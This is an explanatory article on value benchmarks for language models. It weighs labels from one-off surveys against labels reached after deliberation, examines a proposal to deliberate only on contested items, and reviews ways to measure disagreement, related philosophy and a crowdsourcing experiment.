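# Reserving costly deliberation for contested items in value benchmarks

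## Survey labels, deliberated labels and the idea of sorting items between them

A value benchmark is a set of moral or political questions, scenarios or statements, called items, with human answers attached. Researchers use it to test a language model, and the score measures how closely the model's answers match the human ones. The human answers usually come from surveys, in which people respond alone and without preparation. Some researchers think that answers given after briefing and discussion would be a better standard. Those answers cost far more to collect, and a large benchmark has a thousand items or more, so its builders may have to choose which items are worth the expense. One way is to keep the survey answers for items on which nearly everybody agrees and send only the divisive ones to discussion.

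### From an item to a score

"The government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels." The European Social Survey put this statement to people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024, on a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave the same item and 46 others from the survey to ten commercial models. They ran each question 20 times per model and took the most frequent answer. Then they compared that answer with the answers of the survey's 50,116 respondents, person by person:

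$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{model's answer}|}{\text{number of answer options}}$$

If a respondent chose 4 and the model answered 2, the pair scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Each model's overall score is the average across questions and respondents, and the ten models scored between 0.581 and 0.745.

Those figures need some care because an answer in the middle of a five-point scale is never more than two steps from anyone else's, and the two top scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, are the two models that Wightman and colleagues single out for tending towards the mid-point. The comparison also leaves out eight questions that not every model answered. Most of these concern controversial topics or particular institutions, so some of the survey's divisive questions are missing from the result.

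Other benchmarks pool the respondents first. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. For each question, they combined the respondents' choices into a distribution over the answer options, using the survey's weights to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. *Mind the Gap* (2026) builds its standard for Asian public opinion the same way. The model's distribution comes from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters.

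Santurkar and colleagues compared the two distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted in steps along the answer scale. They chose it because the options have an order. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer to the public than one that always picks "not at all", but a measure that ignored the order would rate both as equally wrong. They divided the distance by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1 to get a score between 0 and 1 for the question.

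With only two options, the distance is the difference between two percentages. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) scored models from 2024 and early 2025 this way on 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, where commenters had judged the poster's conduct acceptable or unacceptable. If 70% of the commenters accept an action and the model accepts it in 95% of its runs, the gap on that item is 0.25. The researchers' best baseline method, which pooled the verdicts of several models, left an average gap of 0.22. They cut the gap to 0.08 with prompts that gave the models sets of values drawn from the commenters' reasons.

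In all these cases, the human side of the comparison is a survey label, which is the verdict, or spread of verdicts, obtained by asking people separately, without discussion. (The Reddit data fit this definition only roughly, since commenters can read one another's comments.) A model's score also depends on how its distance from the survey label is measured. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found only a weak correlation between two common ways of measuring the distance between model answers and survey answers. Some value benchmarks use no human label. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) took about 115,000 pairs of opposed prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies and scored whether a model keeps to one position across each pair. Because it compares a model's answers only with each other, it does not require a choice between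 survey and deliberated labels.

### Why some want a deliberated standard

A benchmark's reference standard is the human label against which it scores a model's answer. *Position* (2026), a critique of current moral evaluations, places work on matching the spread of human moral opinion under descriptive ethics, the study of the moral views people hold. Whether those views make a good standard is a separate question. Santurkar and colleagues warned that exactly matching US opinion may be undesirable, and they offered OpinionQA as a probe of model behaviour rather than a target for developers to optimise.

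One complaint about survey labels is that respondents often know little about the question. According to *Deliberative Polling®*, a flyer from Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, conventional polls capture the public's "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". The flyer's explanation is what social scientists call rational ignorance, meaning that one citizen's opinion has so little effect that studying the question is hardly worth the effort. The flyer is advertising an alternative, which is a reason for caution, but the explanation is plausible for an item like the one on incomes, where a careful answer depends on what the measures would cost and who would pay.

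A deliberated label is the verdict, or spread of verdicts, that people give after receiving information and discussing the item. The best-known way to produce one is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. The organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens. They then send them balanced briefing material, bring them together in small groups, and let them question experts who disagree. Finally, they ask the original questions again. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had time and means to consider the matter.

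*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives three reasons for treating the outcome of deliberation as a standard. First, people who disagree about where a policy should go can still accept a fair procedure for discussing it. Second, participants meet facts and objections they would otherwise have missed. Third, when participants change their minds, they do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse, so the process respects their autonomy. The paper applies this standard to chatbots' influence on their users' opinions. Applying it to a model's own verdicts is a further step, but the first two reasons still seem to hold, because a fair procedure and better-informed participants are as relevant to a label as to a change of mind.

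Some work in moral philosophy supports the same conclusion. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that preferences are evidence about what a well-aligned system should do but cannot be the final standard, because some procedure has to weigh them and settle conflicts between them. Its model is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgments, general principles and background theories until they fit together. A weekend of group discussion is much looser, but it is based on the same idea that a judgment gains authority by surviving comparison with other judgments.

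Hewitt and colleagues list several weaknesses of deliberated labels. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing, and no choice is neutral. The method grew out of Western liberal democracy, and its idea of a good process may not suit other cultures. Results also become outdated. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed in the few years since the polls. Deliberated labels also don't capture the reasons behind a verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a verdict from agreement on the reasons for it. A model can match the deliberated verdict on every item while giving reasons that no participant would accept.

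Which label is better depends on what the score is meant to show. A company that wants to know whether its model sounds like a country's present public should use survey labels, even on items where that public is badly informed. Deliberated labels are for supporting the claim that people would stand by a model's verdicts after hearing the other side. Sorting items between the two makes sense only for someone who wants to make that claim but cannot afford deliberation on every item.

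### The triage proposal

Deliberating on thousands of items would be expensive, because it requires moderated small groups, vetted briefing papers and panels of competing experts, as the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* page describes. Hewitt and colleagues got 65 usable items from four large US polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each, compared with the 1,498 items in OpinionQA.

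The triage proposal is a rule for spending a limited budget:

The idea is to survey every item and keep the survey label where a large majority, say 90% or more, gives the same verdict. Every other item goes to deliberation, and the deliberated label replaces the survey label.

An item above the line is a consensus item, and one that substantially divides the population is a contested item. Referred items are those the rule sends to deliberation. Data annotation already has similar practices. For example, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes automatically merging labels with low disagreement, and *Judgment Sieve* (2023) uses group discussions for cases with high disagreement.

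How much the rule saves depends on the benchmark. The dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected are spread almost evenly across five bands of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A 90% threshold would therefore send about four fifths of them to discussion, eliminating most of the saving. These dilemmas come from people asking strangers on a forum whether they behaved badly, and are probably harder than typical survey items, so other benchmarks may send a smaller share to discussion.

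The proposal rests on three premises:

1. Benchmark builders can recognise contested items cheaply.
2. Deliberation changes mainly those items.
3. The resulting mixture of labels still measures what the benchmark claims to measure.

The survey split on an item is an imperfect guide to whether the item is contested. A split from a small sample is unreliable. Russo and colleagues had about 32 judgments per dilemma; in a random sample of that size, an item on which 80% of the population agree will show agreement of 90% or more about one time in eleven. High agreement can also be an artefact of how the labels were produced. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that annotation projects reach high agreement scores by removing dissenting annotators or labels, and then mistake the manufactured consensus for quality. This criticism applies less to a probability survey that keeps and weights every respondent,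 although even there a 95% majority can hide a small group that disagrees for good reason. Nor does a split show whether people disagree because their values clash or merely because the question is unclear.

The claim that deliberation changes mainly contested items is about flip rates. A group's flip rate is the share of its items whose deliberated label differs from the survey label. We can expect it to be higher where opinion is divided, because a shift of six percentage points reverses the majority on an item that splits 55 to 45, while an item that splits 95 to 5 needs a shift of 46. But *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from practitioners at the Center for Deliberative Democracy, describes the method as especially suitable where the public has little information or has not faced the trade-offs. An uninformed public may still agree, for instance by supporting a measure almost unanimously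 because hardly anybody has heard what it costs. Such an item is fact-sensitive, meaning that many people would change their verdict on learning a relevant fact, and selecting items for deliberation only by their level of agreement will miss it.

For the proposal to work, the flip rate must be higher among contested items and also low enough to ignore among consensus items. Consensus items may be far more numerous, so even a small flip rate among them can mean many wrong labels.

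The premise about the mixture partly depends on the one about flips. If discussion would not have changed the verdicts on consensus items, their survey labels match the labels deliberation would have produced, and the combined benchmark is in effect a deliberated one. If discussion would have changed some of those verdicts, the benchmark scores the model against opinion before discussion on some items and after discussion on others, and the average is hard to interpret. The same model would also score lower on a benchmark with a larger share of contested items. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models allocate scarce organs, reports that models can look aligned in clear cases and diverge sharply in contested ones, and Russo and colleagues found the same pattern in their dilemmas.

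### Two purposes and a running example

People may build a value benchmark for either of two purposes, and the triage rule can suit one better than the other.

Benchmark users may want the right label on each item. Developers who inspect the particular items on which a model departs from human judgment need this, as do people who train a model on the labels. Correct labels on other items don't make up for a wrong one, so it makes sense to spend the deliberation budget where wrong labels are most likely. Any consensus item whose label would have flipped under deliberation remains an error.

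They may instead want to estimate a model's average agreement with deliberated judgment, meaning the share of all items on which its verdict matches the one people would reach after discussion. Individual labels matter less here because errors can cancel out, as when one wrong label gives the model a match it doesn't deserve and another takes away a match it does. It is also unnecessary to find all the contested items, since deliberation on a few hundred items drawn at random would give an unbiased estimate with a known margin of error. Selecting items because people disagree about them is not random, and it can bias the estimate in a way that more deliberation of the same kind will not correct.

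A hypothetical benchmark with invented numbers illustrates both purposes. It has 1,000 items, each with two possible verdicts, and each item's label is the majority verdict. On 800 items, the population splits 95 to 5 and the flip rate is 5%. On the other 200, it splits 70 to 30 and the flip rate is 30%. With the line at 90% agreement, the triage rule keeps the survey labels for the 800 items and sends the other 200 to deliberation. Real items do not divide so neatly into two groups, and the builders of a real benchmark would see the splits in their survey but would not know the flip rates.

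## What makes an item contested

People call a moral question contested for several reasons. They may disagree about the answer or be unsure what the question means. The answer may depend on a fact that is in dispute or that few people know. Or people may hold their answers so loosely that an hour's discussion would change them. The triage rule selects items by disagreement alone, which is intended as a proxy for whether discussion would change the answers.

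### Four properties that come apart

Invented items make the differences easier to see.

Suppose a population splits evenly on the statement "A murderer deserves to die." Everybody understands it, both sides have heard the arguments many times, and the split is the same after a weekend of discussion. Deliberation on this item is of no use, even though the item is contested.

Given the item "It is wrong to read another person's messages," some raters picture a jealous husband, while others picture a parent checking a seven-year-old's phone. The item is ambiguous, and everyone might give nearly the same verdict if it specified either case. An ambiguous item can also produce perfect agreement if every rater notices the missing context and picks the middle of the scale.

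In a town where nearly everybody believes that psoriasis is contagious, 95% might agree that "a public pool is right to turn away a swimmer with psoriasis." Psoriasis isn't contagious, and most of them would change their answer if they learned this. The item is fact-sensitive, and its survey label rests on a false belief. Other items depend on facts that a briefing cannot settle because experts still disagree about them. For example, whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive depends largely on whether lobsters feel pain.

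Perhaps 90% of a discussion group agree that children should inherit equal shares of their parents' property, until somebody describes a daughter who gave up her job to nurse both parents. Many then withdraw their agreement because they had not thought of such a case, not because they had misread the statement or held a false belief.

### Measuring division

Suppose five people rate an action as 0 (acceptable), 1 (partly wrong) or 2 (wrong). Three choose 0 and two choose 2. The simplest measure of their disagreement is the majority share, which is the proportion who gave the most common answer. Here it is 3/5, or 0.6.

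Entropy uses the shares of all the answers. If $p_k$ is the share of raters who chose answer $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy of an item's ratings is 0 when everybody agrees and grows as the answers spread over more options. For the ratings 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, it is 0.97. Entropy treats the options as unordered categories, so it would be the same if the two dissenters had both chosen 1 instead of 2.

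Variance does take the order into account. With $N$ raters, ratings $r_j$ and a mean rating $\bar r$, the usual estimate is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_j-\bar r)^2$$

The mean here is 0.8, the squared distances from it add up to 4.8, and dividing by 4 gives 1.2.

Variance does not reveal whether the raters form two opposed camps. For that purpose Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, proposed the Opposition Index:

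$$\text{Index} = 2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three quantities are the shares of raters at the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale. The index is 1 when half the raters are at each end and 0 when either end is empty. For the five ratings above, it is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

| Ratings | Majority share | Entropy | Variance | Opposition Index |
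|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The top three sets have the same majority share, although they describe quite different situations. Entropy is highest for 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, where most raters gave the same middle rating. The Opposition Index puts that set far below the one with two camps, which seems right for moral items. But one dissenter among five, who may have clicked the wrong button, is enough to produce an index of 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 4, Zhang and Çöltekin count 0 and 1 as low and 3 and 4 as high. The index is therefore 0.8 for both 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, although the variance is four times as large in the second set.

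When an item has only two possible verdicts, there is no middle verdict, and the index is twice the minority's share. In the hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, the index is 0.1 for items that split 95 to 5 and 0.6 for those that split 70 to 30. All four measures rank two-verdict items in the same order, so the choice of measure matters only for items with three or more answers.

Zhang and Çöltekin designed the index for data with few raters per item, because statistical tests for two-peaked distributions are unreliable with about five ratings. The index can also be wrong with so few raters. If half of a population would rate an item 0 and the other half would rate it 2, five randomly chosen raters will all give the same rating one time in 16, and the index will then be 0 even though the population is evenly divided.

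None of these measures shows why raters differ. One social media post in Zhang and Çöltekin's data tells men not to use insulting names for their girlfriends, and its offensiveness ratings were 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. They attribute the split to some raters reacting to the insulting words and others to the post's evident purpose of condemning them. Those raters may all hold the same view of insults. They disagree about what counts as an offensive post, which the rating task left open.

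*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) traces disagreement to the raters, the item and the available answers. It scores an item's clarity by the average similarity between its raters' answers, giving less weight to raters who generally disagree with others. It also scores raters by their agreement with others, giving less weight to unclear items, and repeats the two calculations until the scores stabilize. This weighting is sensible when a careless worker mislabels sentences. On moral items, it would also reduce the weight of people with consistent minority views, because they too disagree with most other raters, and contested items would look more settled than they are. *Judgment Sieve* uses range-based measures to separate unsure raters from opposed ones.

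### Whose agreement counts

Agreement of 90% across a population can hide a community in which most members disagree. Suppose a religious minority makes up a tenth of a population. If 99% of the majority and 20% of the minority find an action acceptable, the overall share is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.911. The item passes the 90% threshold and keeps its survey label, although four out of five members of the minority reject the verdict.

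One remedy is to look at the lowest level of agreement in any group. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared methods for picking a few representative opinions out of hundreds that participants had written. One method counts approvals. Another, which practitioners call bridging, ranks each opinion by its approval share in the political group that likes it least:

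$$\text{score}(i) = \min_g \frac{\text{members of group } g \text{ who approve opinion } i}{\text{size of group } g}$$

The action above scores 91% under the first method and 20% under the second. A triage rule that used the second score would send the item to deliberation.

Using the minimum requires the survey to record each person's group and the benchmark's builders to decide which groups matter. Hafid and colleagues note that bridging needs sensitive information, such as political leanings, and depends on the quality of that information. Small groups also give noisy percentages. If 300 respondents fall into five groups of 60, and true agreement is exactly 90% in every group, at least one group will come out below 90% in about nine surveys out of ten. A rule based on the minimum would refer many items for deliberation that are no more divisive than the ones it keeps, unless the sample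 is large or the threshold is lower.

Even without hidden groups, whether an item counts as consensus depends on the population chosen. *Foreign Aid 2025* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports that 89% of 1,160 US adults surveyed wanted the country to spend at least 1% of the federal budget on foreign aid, including 94% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans. If consensus requires 90% agreement, the item goes to deliberation in a benchmark of US opinion but keeps its survey label in a benchmark of Democratic opinion. The choice of population can also change the majority answer. In the same survey, 58% of the whole sample opposed abolishing the US Agency for International Development, while 60% of Republicans supported abolition.

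Pooling populations can also make an item contested when each population has a consensus on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others reject. If one country splits 95 to 5 in favour and an equally large one splits 95 to 5 against, the pooled item splits 50 to 50. The two publics may not be contradicting each other, since each may mean only that polygamy is right or wrong under the conditions of its own society. A discussion group drawn from both countries might discover this, but naming the country in the survey would have avoided the confusion.

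Questions on the same topic can divide people to different degrees. In the US consultations that Hafid and colleagues analysed, fewer than 5% of participants approved none of five randomly chosen opinions on what makes a protest inappropriate. For opinions on what makes a protest appropriate, the figure was over 20%. Benchmark builders who classify whole topics as settled or divisive would miss such differences.

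### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, which helps explain why discussion would change people's answers to some divided items and not others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when they favour or oppose things in ways that cannot all be satisfied. For example, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway, so they disagree in attitude even though they share the relevant beliefs.

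Stevenson thought that moral disputes nearly always involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In a dispute over wages, a union and a company may hold different beliefs about the cost of living and the company's earnings, and they also want different outcomes. In his view, the clash of attitudes makes the dispute a moral one. The issue would remain open if the two sides agreed on every figure but still wanted different things, and it would close once they wanted the same thing, even if some of the figures were still in doubt.

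This was part of a larger theory that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes. Moral realists, who hold that there are objective moral truths, reject that theory and treat moral disagreement as a conflict of beliefs. Benchmark builders don't have to take a side, because both camps can accept that moral disagreements typically come with clashing desires and often stem from different beliefs about non-moral facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

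A briefing paper should change people's verdicts on an item to the extent that those verdicts rest on beliefs the briefing corrects. But attitudes determine which disputed beliefs are relevant, according to Oxford University Press's summary of Stevenson's essay on ethical disagreement. For example, evidence about deterrence matters to someone who supports the death penalty in order to prevent murders, but hardly matters to someone who supports it because they think murderers deserve it.

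Discussion can also change attitudes directly. Stevenson distinguished reasons, which are statements of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter someone's attitude, from persuasion, which shapes attitudes through other uses of language. Participants in a deliberation encounter both, and a changed verdict does not show which one caused the change. This matters to anyone who values deliberated labels on the assumption that people change their minds for reasons they endorse.

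Stevenson's account also covers a single undecided person, whom he described as being in disagreement with himself. A rater may understand an item about assisted dying and still choose the middle of the scale because she feels strongly pulled both ways. Her rating looks the same in the data as one from a rater who found the wording unclear. Better wording will help the confused rater but not the conflicted one, who might benefit from a discussion instead.

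### Would agreement on the facts end most moral disputes?

Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, quotes Richard Boyd's view that agreement on non-moral issues "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions, and Russ Shafer-Landau's milder view that it would eliminate a great deal. If Boyd is right, most contested items are fact-sensitive, and a good briefing on the facts would turn them into consensus items.

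Smyth gives two main reasons for doubt. One is that many apparently factual questions are actually moral questions. Opponents in the abortion debate may seem to disagree about a fact, whether a fetus is a person. But people generally apply the word "person" to beings they already think have a certain moral importance, so no briefing could settle whether a fetus is a person without taking a side.

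The other reason, from psychology, is that people often reach a moral verdict by intuition and find factual reasons for it afterwards. Someone who thinks cockroaches ought to be exterminated may say that they spread disease, but would probably keep that view even if this turned out to be false. Smyth suggests the same test for the death penalty, asking whether you would change your view on learning that the other side was right about deterrence. He expects most people to find that they wouldn't. He roughly calculates that if three quarters of moral beliefs come from intuition, the chance that both parties to a disagreement hold theirs mainly for factual reasons is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%.

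That figure deserves little weight. The three quarters is an assumption chosen for illustration, and multiplying it treats the two parties' ways of thinking as independent. The figure also leaves out the many cases in which only one party relies on facts, where a correction could still change that party's verdict. Smyth's argument is mainly about disagreement over core convictions such as human equality. He concedes that people give up weakly held views more easily, and views on a typical survey item about budgets or regulations are closer to those.

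Polling on foreign aid gives some evidence about such an item. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that US adults guessed on average that aid took 26% of the federal budget, and 58% said the country had been spending too much before President Trump took office. After hearing that the real share was about 1%, only 34% said so, so the original majority view seems to have rested on the wrong number. IGC (2026), an institute at Florida State University, reports that Americans asked in surveys how much the country should spend on aid name amounts far above what it does spend.

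Hearing the figure did not end the dispute. Afterward, 50% of Republicans, 39% of independents and 15% of Democrats still said "too much", according to KFF. The drop was similar across the parties, so the distance between them stayed roughly the same. The minority on the question went from 42% to 34%, which is only slightly less division than before. Respondents answered the same question again right after a correction, so some may have sensed what was expected of them. Taken at face value, the experiment supports neither Boyd nor the idea that facts make no difference, since one fact changed the answers of about a quarter of the population while about a third still said "too much".

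Philosophers call moral disagreement radical if it would survive under the best conditions people could hope for, and how much of it would is an open question. Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he could not explain by different factual beliefs. More recent work points to the greater acceptance of violent responses to insults in the American South, which the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute to a culture of honour with roots in herding societies. Critics answer that the people in these studies had not tested their views by systematic reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, confident estimates are premature until philosophers agree on what counts as a shortcoming in someone's thinking. Benchmark builders have an easier question, because they only need to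 know how much disagreement would remain after a few days of briefing and discussion, and they can find that out by trying.

### Essentially contested concepts

Some items stay contested because of the words they contain. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that the proper use of certain concepts inevitably involves endless disputes about how to use them properly. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. He wrote that no argument resolves these disputes, although respectable arguments and evidence sustain them.

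He explained the idea with an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, that has no points or judges. The team that plays best holds the title of champions. Each team has its own style, with one bowling for speed and another for direction, and every team's supporters sincerely call their own side the champions. They are all talking about the same title in the same game, but they weigh the parts of good play differently, and no general principle settles who is right.

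Gallie's conditions follow from this picture. The concept must be used to praise an achievement, and the achievement must have several parts that people can rank in different orders and be open to change as circumstances do. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the word. Two further conditions distinguish such concepts from mere confusion. All parties must appeal to a common model, as rival democrats appeal to a long tradition of revolts against inequality, and their competition must plausibly help sustain or develop the model's achievement. Gallie admitted that none of his examples fits all seven conditions perfectly, and he asked whether competition over democracy might instead inflame conflict.

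Items that contain such a concept are a problem for benchmark builders because they look ambiguous. Take the statement "It is fair that a surgeon earns five times as much as a hospital cleaner." Gallie found two ideas in the popular notion of social justice: reward according to merit, and cooperation that secures a decent life for everyone who takes part. An editor who wants clear items might replace the statement with two: "Long training justifies higher pay" and "Everyone who works should earn enough to live decently." Large majorities might accept both. The benchmark would then have two consensus items instead of one contested item, and it would no longer test how a model weighs merit against need, which was the point in dispute.

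Deliberation will not settle such an item either, but it may still change the results. Gallie's teams have floating supporters as well as loyal ones, and they win over the floating ones by the quality of their play and also by the loudness of their applause. A discussion group may have floating members too. The deliberated label can therefore differ from the survey label, and some of the difference may come from how loudly members supported a position rather than how well they argued for it.

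### The quantity the triage rule needs

Deliberation is worth paying for when it is likely to produce a different label. For an item $i$ with survey label $S_i$ and deliberated label $D_i$, the relevant quantity is the expected difference

$$E\left[\,d(S_i, D_i) \mid x_i\,\right]$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two labels and $x_i$ stands for everything the builders know about the item before anyone deliberates. If the label is the majority verdict, $d$ is 1 when the majority changes and 0 otherwise, and the expected difference is the probability of a flip. If the label is the whole spread of verdicts, $d$ can be the number of percentage points by which the spread shifts.

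These two versions can give different results. On KFF's question, the share who said "too much" fell by 24 points and the majority flipped. Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid* reports a 2026 poll of 2,022 US voters for the Rockefeller Foundation. Support for foreign aid rose from 54% to 70% after voters heard the 1% figure and a briefing on what aid had accomplished, a 16-point shift with no flip. An item that goes from 51% to 49% counts as a flip although almost nobody has changed their mind. Neither poll involved deliberation, and the voters' briefing covered only achievements, but the same arithmetic would apply to deliberated labels.

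The survey split determines only how large a shift would flip an item's label, not how large a shift to expect. The expected shift depends on how many people hold a false belief that matters to their verdict, misread the item, or have not heard an argument that would change their mind. The pool item's label flips only if agreement shifts by more than 45 points. If 70% of those who agreed did so only because they thought psoriasis was contagious, agreement falls from 95% to 28.5% once they learn the truth, and the label flips. A very small shift would flip the murderer item's label, but no shift occurs. A triage rule based on division therefore gets both items wrong, because it sends the murderer item to deliberation and keeps the survey label on the pool item.

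Division is thus a proxy for the expected difference, so models that predict division from an item's text predict that difference only indirectly. The proxy works well if discussion shifts opinion by similar amounts on most items, but not if the largest shifts happen on items where people agree because they share a mistake.

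## Procedures that send only some items to discussion

Long before value benchmarks existed, medical panels and crowdsourcing researchers were collecting separate judgments first and focusing discussion on the cases where those judgments differed. Their procedures vary in what triggers a discussion and in whether it produces a verdict, a new set of ratings or a rule for rating other items. *Judgment Sieve*, a procedure by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, resembles the triage proposal and also separates ambiguous items from disputed ones.

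### Ranges instead of single ratings

Raters in this procedure mark a range on the scale rather than a point. Someone judging the toxicity of an online comment moves a slider to the lowest rating she would accept and then to the highest, using reference comments along the scale as a guide. If she is unsure, her range is wide. Two raters who are confident but disagree give narrow ranges in different places.

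Let the scale run from 0 to 1, and let rater $i$'s range run from $l_i$ to $u_i$. With $N$ raters, an item's ambiguity is the average width of the ranges:

$$M_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(u_i - l_i)$$

The disagreement score starts from the share of rater $i$'s range that also lies within rater $j$'s:

$$O_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(\min(u_i,u_j)-\max(l_i,l_j),\,0\big)}{u_i-l_i}$$

Wide ranges often overlap by accident. The formula therefore subtracts the overlap expected if $j$'s range were in a random place, which the researchers take to be the width of that range. Adding up over the other raters, averaging, and reversing the sign gives the score:

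$$M_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[O_{ij}-(u_j-l_j)\big]$$

If one rater marks 0.1 to 0.3 and another marks 0.7 to 0.9, the ambiguity and the disagreement are both 0.2. If both mark 0.2 to 0.8, the ambiguity is 0.6 and the disagreement is −0.4. A disagreement of zero means the ranges overlap as much as chance would predict.

The disagreement score would be a poor choice for moral items. When two ranges don't overlap, the score equals their average width, however far apart they are. Two people with firm views at opposite ends of the scale, each with a range 0.05 wide, therefore score only 0.05, while two less certain people whose ranges are 0.4 wide and don't overlap score 0.4. A value benchmark could still use the ranges to measure ambiguity, but it would need another measure of division, such as the distance between the midpoints.

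If an item's ambiguity score is above a set threshold, somebody collects more context and attaches it to the item. If its disagreement score is above a separate threshold, new raters rate the item, see one another's ranges and discuss them in a live chat. They then write a guideline to prevent similar disagreements and add it to the instructions for the whole task. Raters can repeat the cycle until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

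### What the experiment found

Chen and Zhang tested the two remedies on two tasks with 50 items each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, rated the similarity of two words or the toxicity of a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each task, 25 workers rated items without either remedy, another 25 with added context, and another 25 with the guidelines. The added context was an example sentence for each word, or the comment that the rated one replied to. Every worker rated ten items, so each item received five ratings per condition.

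The guidelines came from 20 other workers per task, who chatted in groups of two or three. The researchers collected a proposal for each item, removed the duplicates and added six guidelines to the word task and five to the toxicity task. The experiment did not reserve discussion for the disputed items, but the researchers worked out afterwards what doing so would have achieved.

A worker who rated ten items earned $5 on the word task or $7 on the toxicity task, including payments for training and completion. Discussion participants earned $20 for about an hour, with a possible bonus of $4. Five ratings of an item cost $2.50 or $3.50 and discussing it cost $8, before bonuses and platform fees. At that price, discussing every item in a 1,000-item benchmark would cost $8,000, which a builder with a research grant could afford. Reserving discussion for contested items becomes worthwhile when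 the method is as expensive as a deliberative poll.

| Change from the original ratings | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, with context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The drops in the top two rows were statistically significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01, but the rises in the bottom row were not. Applying guidelines to all 50 items had no significant effect on either score, and average disagreement rose slightly in both tasks. The guidelines also made the most disputed word pairs more ambiguous. The researchers suspect that raters had more kinds of similarity to consider and no context to help them choose. Context can also increase ambiguity, as it did for the pair "bank, money" when the example sentence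 turned out to be about a river bank.

The researchers estimated the effect of the full procedure by simulating it with ratings they already had. For items in the top tenth for ambiguity, they used the ratings from the context condition. Of the remaining items, they gave those in the top tenth for disagreement the ratings from the guideline condition and left the others unchanged. They dealt with ambiguity first because earlier work had found that discussion can fail when context is missing. Both average scores fell in both tasks, by at most 8.7%, but none of the drops was significant. The simulation changed no more than a fifth of the items, so a small overall effect is unsurprising.

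### How much of the drop is real

The top tenth of 50 items is five items. The researchers picked them by their original scores and then measured the drop from those same scores, which makes some drop likely even if nothing has changed. With only five raters, an item can score high partly because it happened to get raters who disagreed, and five new raters will probably disagree less. If $\mu$ is the average score of all items and $r$ is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same items, the expected second score is roughly

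$$E[\text{second}\mid\text{first}] = \mu + r\,(\text{first}-\mu)$$

Suppose the average is 10, an item scores 20, and $r$ is 0.6. The expected second score is 16, a 20% drop even without guidelines. These numbers are invented, but they show that a drop of the reported size could occur without any effect of discussion.

The context condition partly answers this objection. New raters scored the same disputed items there too, so chance alone should have lowered disagreement about equally in both conditions. Yet disagreement differed significantly from the original ratings only with the guidelines, which is some evidence that they helped. But context tended to raise disagreement slightly across the whole set, which may have hidden a chance drop in that condition. Comparing guidelines with context directly is more informative, and the paper reports no significant difference between them. A group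 of new workers rating the items under the original instructions would have settled the question, but the experiment didn't include one.

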